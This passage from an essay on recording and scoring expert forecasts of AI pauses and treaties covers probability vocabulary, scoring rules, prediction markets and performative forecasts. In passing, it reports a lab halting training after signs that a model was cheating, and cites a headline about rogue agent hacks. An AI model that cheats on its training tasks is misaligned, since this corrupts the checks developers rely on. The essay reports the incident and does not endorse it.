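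Some of the arms control cases fail the test. Reagan offered the zero option despite experts' doubts, so those doubts cannot explain why Moscow refused it for years. American officials also negotiated despite doubting that the ban on biological weapons could be verified, though their doubts may have made the protocol easier to reject.

A more systematic test could follow research on schools. Biggs describes studies in Michigan which found that teachers' expectations were mostly accurate but had a modest effect on pupils' later performance, even after the researchers allowed for earlier performance. Researchers could do something similar for proposed treaties by recording the available technology, each government's position and the experts' forecasts before anyone decided whether to negotiate. If governments were less likely to try measures that experts had rated infeasible, even after the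 researchers allowed for the technology and the governments' positions, the forecasts would be a likely reason, though experts may also know things that the researchers failed to record.

Funding decisions might give a cleaner comparison. Suppose an agency assigns proposals for inspection technology to reviewers roughly at random, and some reviewers are habitually more pessimistic than others. If the proposals that pessimists review get less money, and working devices later come mostly from the other proposals, the reviewers' pessimism has kept some devices from being built. If nearly all the extra projects funded on the optimists' advice fail, the pessimists were right to turn such projects down.

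## How forecasters should score feasibility claims

Nobody can check whether an expert's pessimism was accurate, or whether it helped cause a failure, unless the expert recorded their forecast beforehand. The word "unrealistic" is too vague to serve as that record. Forecasters instead describe an event precisely, give it a probability, and score the probability after a deadline. This is harder for treaties and moratoria than for elections, because most proposed measures never happen and even a long record may be weak evidence of accuracy. A respected expert's forecast can also change what governments do.

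### From "unrealistic" to a number

In March 1951, American intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls that a State Department official asked him what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the sentence, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

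He and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a chart that gave each phrase a number:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

Kent wanted to use "possible" only for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and to ban phrases such as "serious possibility". Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought a writer could convey only a general sense of the odds, and he gave up on getting everyone to use a fixed vocabulary. David Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement about "probable" but much disagreement about other expressions.

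The chart has no entry for "infeasible" or "unrealistic", and either word could mean "almost certainly not" or only "probably not". An expert who calls 20 measures unrealistic should expect fewer than one of them to happen if the word means a 2% chance, and eight if it means a 40% chance. An expert who has no idea of the odds can say so, but then has no grounds for calling the measure unrealistic.

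The probability has to refer to a named measure, named actors and a date. "A pause with China is unrealistic" could become: "By 31 December 2030, the United States and China will sign an agreement that bars companies in both countries, for at least six months, from training any model with more than 10²⁷ operations." The forecast also needs resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether it came true. These might require both governments to confirm the text, rule out a joint statement of intentions, and name a referee to decide doubtful cases. Whether the two countries keep the agreement is a separate question with its own deadline.

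The expert should also give separate forecasts for the chance of a serious attempt and the chance that such an attempt would succeed. "Serious attempt" needs criteria too, such as three rounds of formal talks on a draft text between authorised delegations. Without them, pessimists can claim after any failure that the governments really tried, and optimists can deny it.

### Two ways to keep score

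The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The logarithmic score depends on the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened:

logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Written this way, both are penalties, so lower is better. Three forecasts of the same treaty would score as follows:

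| Forecast | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if not | Logarithmic, if it happens | Logarithmic, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.36 |

Both scores are "proper", which means forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose an expert thinks the treaty has a 10% chance. Reporting 10% gives an expected Brier score of 0.10 × 0.81 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.090. Reporting 1% gives 0.098, and reporting 30% gives 0.130.

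The Brier score does little to discourage experts from exaggerating how infeasible a measure is. If an expert thinks a measure has a 10% chance of proving feasible but reports 1%, the expected penalty rises by only 9%, compared with 44% under the logarithmic score. An expert who says "impossible", meaning 0%, and is wrong gets an infinite logarithmic penalty. The logarithmic score is therefore better for identifying people who dismiss measures too confidently, although a single surprise can dominate a forecaster's record.

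Neither score means much without a comparison. If 2% of proposed treaties succeed, a forecaster who knows only that rate and always says 2% will average a Brier score of about 0.02, which looks excellent. An expert shows skill only by beating that base-rate forecast on the same questions.

Scoring the two parts separately reveals differences that the overall forecast hides. Take again the two experts who each gave a pause a 3% chance, the first from a 5% chance of an attempt and a 60% chance of success, and the colleague from the reverse. Their Brier scores on the two parts would be:

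| What happens | First expert: attempt, success | Colleague: attempt, success |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries | 0.0025, not scored | 0.36, not scored |
| An attempt fails | 0.90, 0.36 | 0.16, 0.0025 |
| An attempt succeeds | 0.90, 0.16 | 0.16, 0.90 |

If no government makes an attempt, the record still shows that the first expert was better at predicting that, but not which expert was right about whether an attempt would succeed.

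### Why a run of failures proves little

Suppose that one forecaster gives each of 20 measures a 1% chance, another gives each a 5% chance, and none of the measures happens. The 1% forecaster has the better score, but the result would have been unsurprising either way. If the true chance is 1% each time and the cases are independent, all 20 measures fail 82% of the time. If it is 5%, they all fail 36% of the time. The evidence favours the 1% forecaster by

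(0.99 ÷ 0.95)²⁰ ≈ 2.3 to 1.

Reaching 20 to 1 would take about 73 failures in a row. If just one of the first 20 measures had succeeded, the evidence would have favoured the 5% forecaster by about 2.3 to 1 instead.

Real cases are also not independent, so forecasters learn less from each one. If twenty proposals for an agreement between Washington and Beijing all fail because the same two leaders distrust each other, they provide little more evidence than one failure.

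Forecasters could learn faster by asking about events that are more likely or whose outcomes will be known sooner, such as a legislature holding a hearing or a trial inspection finding a planted violation. Predicting these well would be some evidence of good judgment about treaties, though skill at predicting hearings might not carry over.

### Questions about AI pauses and treaties

In *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing*, a question opened in March 2024, the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether any of the three companies would announce before 2026 that it was halting, on safety grounds, every training run over some size. A pause of any length would count. The combined forecast of 85 people was 2.5% in mid-2025 and 0.1% by October. Less time remained for an announcement, so the forecast could fall even if no one had come to think a pause less feasible.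 On the play-money betting site Manifold, the price on a copy of the question, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, was 12% at one point.

Two Metaculus users, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023), also asked whether companies would pause work on a model because of dangerous capabilities, and the question resolved "no" for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in January 2025. Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) asked about a joint commitment to constrain capabilities before 2026, and the forecast stood at 0.5% that November.

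The real-money exchange Kalshi worded its question much more broadly. Its official terms, *AIPAUSE*, state that the contract pays out if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses "development or training on any model", or any other AI research, for safety reasons. The version that runs until the end of 2026 stood at 10% on 3 June, according to ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* (2026). In January, a trader quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market* called the question "so weird", because companies routinely pause development and delay models over safety concerns.

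The trader had a point. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discloses that in February Anthropic threw away three days of a model's training after seeing signs that the model was cheating. In April the company stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month to fix similar problems. The contract's literal wording might have covered either event. But the rules summary Kalshi showed traders named only *The New York Times* as the source for checking the outcome, so the 10% may have been partly a forecast of what that newspaper would report.

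Later in the year, traders thought a pause much more likely. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reported the price on Polymarket, another betting site, on 10 October. That 40% is not directly comparable with Kalshi's 10%, which covered four companies and almost seven months. Anthropic had also paused some of its training that summer, so traders needed to know whether another partial pause would count.

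The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in July 2026 two AI systems built for forecasting gave a 1% and a 2.2% chance of a US–China treaty that slows AI development and uses cryptography to check what data centres are doing. The post's author, who belongs to a movement that has put money and effort into such a treaty, doubted the figures. He argued that AI forecasters have mostly proved themselves on short-term questions such as elections, and that AI experts have sometimes predicted the course of AI better than skilled general forecasters. These doubts are reasonable, though he admits it looks bad to reject the systems the first time they challenge his views. The post gives no deadline for the treaty, so nobody could score either figure as published.

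### Whether the 2026 halts count as pauses

OpenAI announced its halt on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that other research and product work continued, and that OpenAI had never before paused any AI development over safety.

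Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and had since resumed most of the work. In November it delayed pretraining its next model until January. Whether any of this was a "pause" depends on the wording:

| What the question requires | OpenAI, August | Anthropic, August | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pause in work on any model, for safety reasons (Kalshi) | Yes | Yes | Probably |
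| A pause of all training runs above a certain size (Metaculus) | Probably not | No | Probably not |
| A verifiable pause of at least six months by every leading developer (the 2023 open letter) | No | No | No |

The Metaculus wording is the hardest to apply. OpenAI held back its largest run while smaller ones continued, which resembles a limit on size. But it did not announce a pause on every run above that size, and its statement covered only one stage of training. In August, Anthropic chose what to stop based on risk rather than size. Its November delay affected one model, although a lenient judge might count it if the company had no other run that large. All three halts came after the question's deadline, so none would count regardless.

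Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* uses a third wording, under which delayed releases also count. It stood at 25% in May 2026. The company must have a market capitalisation above $100 billion or annual revenue above $50 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that both companies were preparing trillion-dollar share offerings that summer. Neither was yet listed, so it is unclear whether either had a "market capitalisation" in August. Whoever wrote the question probably meant to include companies like these and could have named them.

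Commentators disagreed about the halts in a similar way. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) said of the two companies that "neither is stopping". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the temporary changes were a good first step but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Anthropic distinguishes between a company putting safety ahead of speed in its own work and a system for pacing the whole field. Events in August proved wrong any forecaster who gave a low probability to any pause at all, but not one who gave a low probability only to a coordinated pause.

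The words "for safety reasons" are also hard to score, because outsiders cannot see a company's motives. The Metaculus question depended only on whether the company cited safety, which anyone can check in the announcement. But a company could cite safety when the real cause of a delay was a shortage of chips.

### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, for example, "If the two governments begin formal talks, there is a 15% chance that they will sign a limit by 2030." If the talks never begin, no one can observe how they would have gone, so the organisers have to annul the forecast, and nobody gains or loses points.

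In the Conditional Cup, a Metaculus contest, 11 people estimated the chance of a US–China AI treaty. They gave it a 1% chance if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and 5% if it did not. The TikTok condition resolved "yes" and the treaty did not happen, so the 1% forecast earned a Brier score of 0.0001. Metaculus annulled the 5% forecast.

When the condition is unlikely to be met, many forecasts are annulled and can't be scored. If each measure has a 5% chance of being seriously attempted, forecasters need about 20 conditional questions, on average, to get one they can score.

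The TikTok example also shows how a conditional forecast can mislead. It may look as if banning TikTok would cut the chance of a treaty by four-fifths, but the forecasters could have given the same figures if they thought a ban had no effect at all. Suppose that relations between the two countries are equally likely to be good or bad. When they are bad, a ban has a 90% chance and a treaty 0.5%. When they are good, a ban has a 10% chance and a treaty 5.5%. News of a ban then makes bad relations more likely, and the chances of a treaty are:

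- If there is a ban: 0.90 × 0.5% + 0.10 × 5.5% = 1%.
- If there is no ban: 0.10 × 0.5% + 0.90 × 5.5% = 5%.

The same problem affects forecasts of success given an attempt, because governments usually try when the prospects are already good. Suppose there is a 10% chance that two governments are willing to make a deal. If they are willing, they have an 80% chance of trying, and an attempt has a 60% chance of success. If they are reluctant, they have a 5% chance of trying, and an attempt has a 5% chance of success. The correct forecast of success given an attempt is 40%. But if campaigners pushed the governments into talks whether or not they were willing, the chance of success would be only about 11%, so the 40% forecast would greatly overstate the benefit of forcing an attempt.

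Astral Codex Ten argues that no wording of a conditional market can express the causal claim the market's author probably intended, and suggests asking an AI forecaster for the causal estimate directly, while accepting that nobody can grade the answer for certain. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute also asked about effects directly at a 2023 workshop, where about 20 experts and professional forecasters compared the future with and without particular AI policies. On average only five or six answered each question, and the organisers warned against treating the results as authoritative.

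Assigning a measure at random removes the problem. For example, an agency could choose by lottery which of several similar laboratories get random inspections, and score forecasts of what happens in each group. This method won't work for treaties between rival powers, because nobody can choose at random which powers negotiate one.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

The calculations so far have assumed that a forecast doesn't affect the event. Suppose instead that the chance of a treaty is 10% plus half the probability a trusted expert announces. If the expert announces 20%, the chance becomes 10% + 10% = 20%, and the forecast is correct. If the expert announces 40%, the chance is only 30%.

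A public forecast can be accurate even though people respond to it, provided the forecaster allows for the response. A forecast that is correct once people have reacted to it is called a fixed point. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) cites two works from 1954 for this idea, one by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and one by Herbert Simon on election forecasts.

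*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) notes that if an outcome's probability changes smoothly with the forecast, there is at least one fixed point, meaning a forecast that is correct after people react to it, and there may be several. In the paper's example of a newspaper that predicts a bank run, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct once readers have reacted. Accuracy alone gives the newspaper no reason to choose the 10% forecast, although the bank's customers would much prefer it.

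If the response to a forecast changes abruptly at some threshold, there may be no correct forecast. Boeken and colleagues imagine that officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%, and that distancing always prevents the cases. A high forecast is then wrong because officials act on it and prevent the cases, while a low one is wrong because officials do nothing and the cases occur.

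Ordinary scoring rules can also reward an inaccurate forecast. In the treaty example, an expert who announces the correct 20% has an expected Brier score of 0.16. Announcing 0% instead lowers the chance of a treaty to 10%, which improves the expected score to 0.10, the best available, even though the forecast is inaccurate. Under the logarithmic score, announcing 0% is far too risky, but the best expected score still comes from announcing between 5% and 6%, when the chance of a treaty would be about 13%.

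Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule fails in some case like this one. They also prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point. Errors of more than five to ten percentage points were common in their simulations. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating events.

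This problem has partial solutions. Chan constructs a simple class of scoring rules that removes the reward for manipulation in his model. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for a yes-or-no question, if the forecaster's influence is limited, a scoring rule can make the best forecast arbitrarily close to a fixed point. They prove that this is impossible with three or more outcomes, so their solution doesn't apply to a single forecast that covers "no attempt", "failed attempt" and "success".

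Most experts have too little influence for this to matter much. It matters more for the head of a leading AI company or a government's chief negotiator, whose statements other people act on.

### Sealed forecasts, conditions and partial credit

The simplest way to prevent a forecast from discouraging people from attempting the measure is to keep it secret until the deadline. An expert could deposit it with a university or journal, or publish a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change to the text. Whoever holds the forecasts should open all of them on the agreed date, or experts will reveal only their successes.

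Secrecy also makes the forecast useless to a government that has to decide now, and it does not stop the expert from calling the measure infeasible on television. But researchers could compare the sealed forecast with the expert's public statements. If the expert's sealed forecast gave the measure a 15% chance of being feasible while the expert was publicly calling it impossible, the public claim was exaggerated.

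Conditional questions let experts advise a government openly. Boeken and colleagues show that these questions solve the problem of forecasts influencing outcomes if the condition covers every route by which the forecast could do so. In their Covid-19 example, the forecast affects cases only through the officials' decision on distancing, so a forecaster can correctly predict many cases without distancing and few with it. Making a treaty forecast conditional on an attempt removes its effect on whether governments try, but a gloomy forecast might still lead negotiators to make less effort or legislators to vote against ratification.

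A conditional forecast can go untested because it discourages people from meeting its condition. If an expert says that talks would have a 2% chance of success and governments believe it, they may never hold talks, and the organisers will annul the forecast. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can fail for this kind of reason even when the condition covers every route. Organisers should therefore publish how many of each expert's forecasts they annulled, and not count those as successes.

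Partial credit deals with the different problem that one yes-or-no question wastes information. The organisers list several versions of a measure from weakest to strongest, and forecasters give a probability for each. Suppose that two experts had forecast these four in January 2026, all with a deadline at the end of the year:

| Version | First expert | Second expert | Outcome by early December |
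|---|---|---|---|
| One leading company halts some training for two weeks, citing safety | 80% | 10% | Yes |
| One leading company halts all large training runs for six months | 10% | 2% | No |
| Three leading companies jointly halt large training runs | 5% | 1% | No |
| The United States and China sign a limit on training | 1% | 1% | No |

If nothing changes by the end of the month, the average Brier score will be 0.01 for the first expert and 0.20 for the second. Both gave the treaty the same probability, so their scores on that question alone would be identical. The full list shows that the second expert was wrong to think any restraint so unlikely.

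The organisers must fix the list of versions in advance, or optimists will claim afterwards that they had meant a small step. They should also report a separate score for each version, because an expert who predicts two-week halts well could have a good average despite a poor record on treaties.

An influential expert should probably publish a forecast of whether the measure would succeed if attempted, make a sealed forecast of whether it will be attempted, and list weaker versions of the measure. For everyone else, an ordinary dated forecast is enough, and is far better than calling the measure "unrealistic".

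### A template for recording a claim

The entries on the right are an invented example:

| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| Original claim, speaker and date | "A pause with China is unrealistic", an adviser, 10 December 2026 |
| Main ground | Refusal: Beijing would not consent |
| Measure and actors | The United States and China bar training runs above 10²⁷ operations for at least six months |
| Deadline | Signed by 31 December 2030 |
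| What counts as a serious attempt | Three rounds of formal talks on a draft text |
| Chance of an attempt | 20% |
| Chance of success given an attempt | 15% |
| Overall chance | 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% |
| Resolution criteria and referee | Both governments confirm the signed text; a named university panel decides doubtful cases |
| Weaker version | A signed agreement to test models before release: 12% |
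| What would change the forecast | A serious accident, or a change of leader in either country |
| Speaker's interests | Advises a company that a pause would affect |
| Public or sealed | Success given an attempt is public; the rest is sealed until January 2031 |
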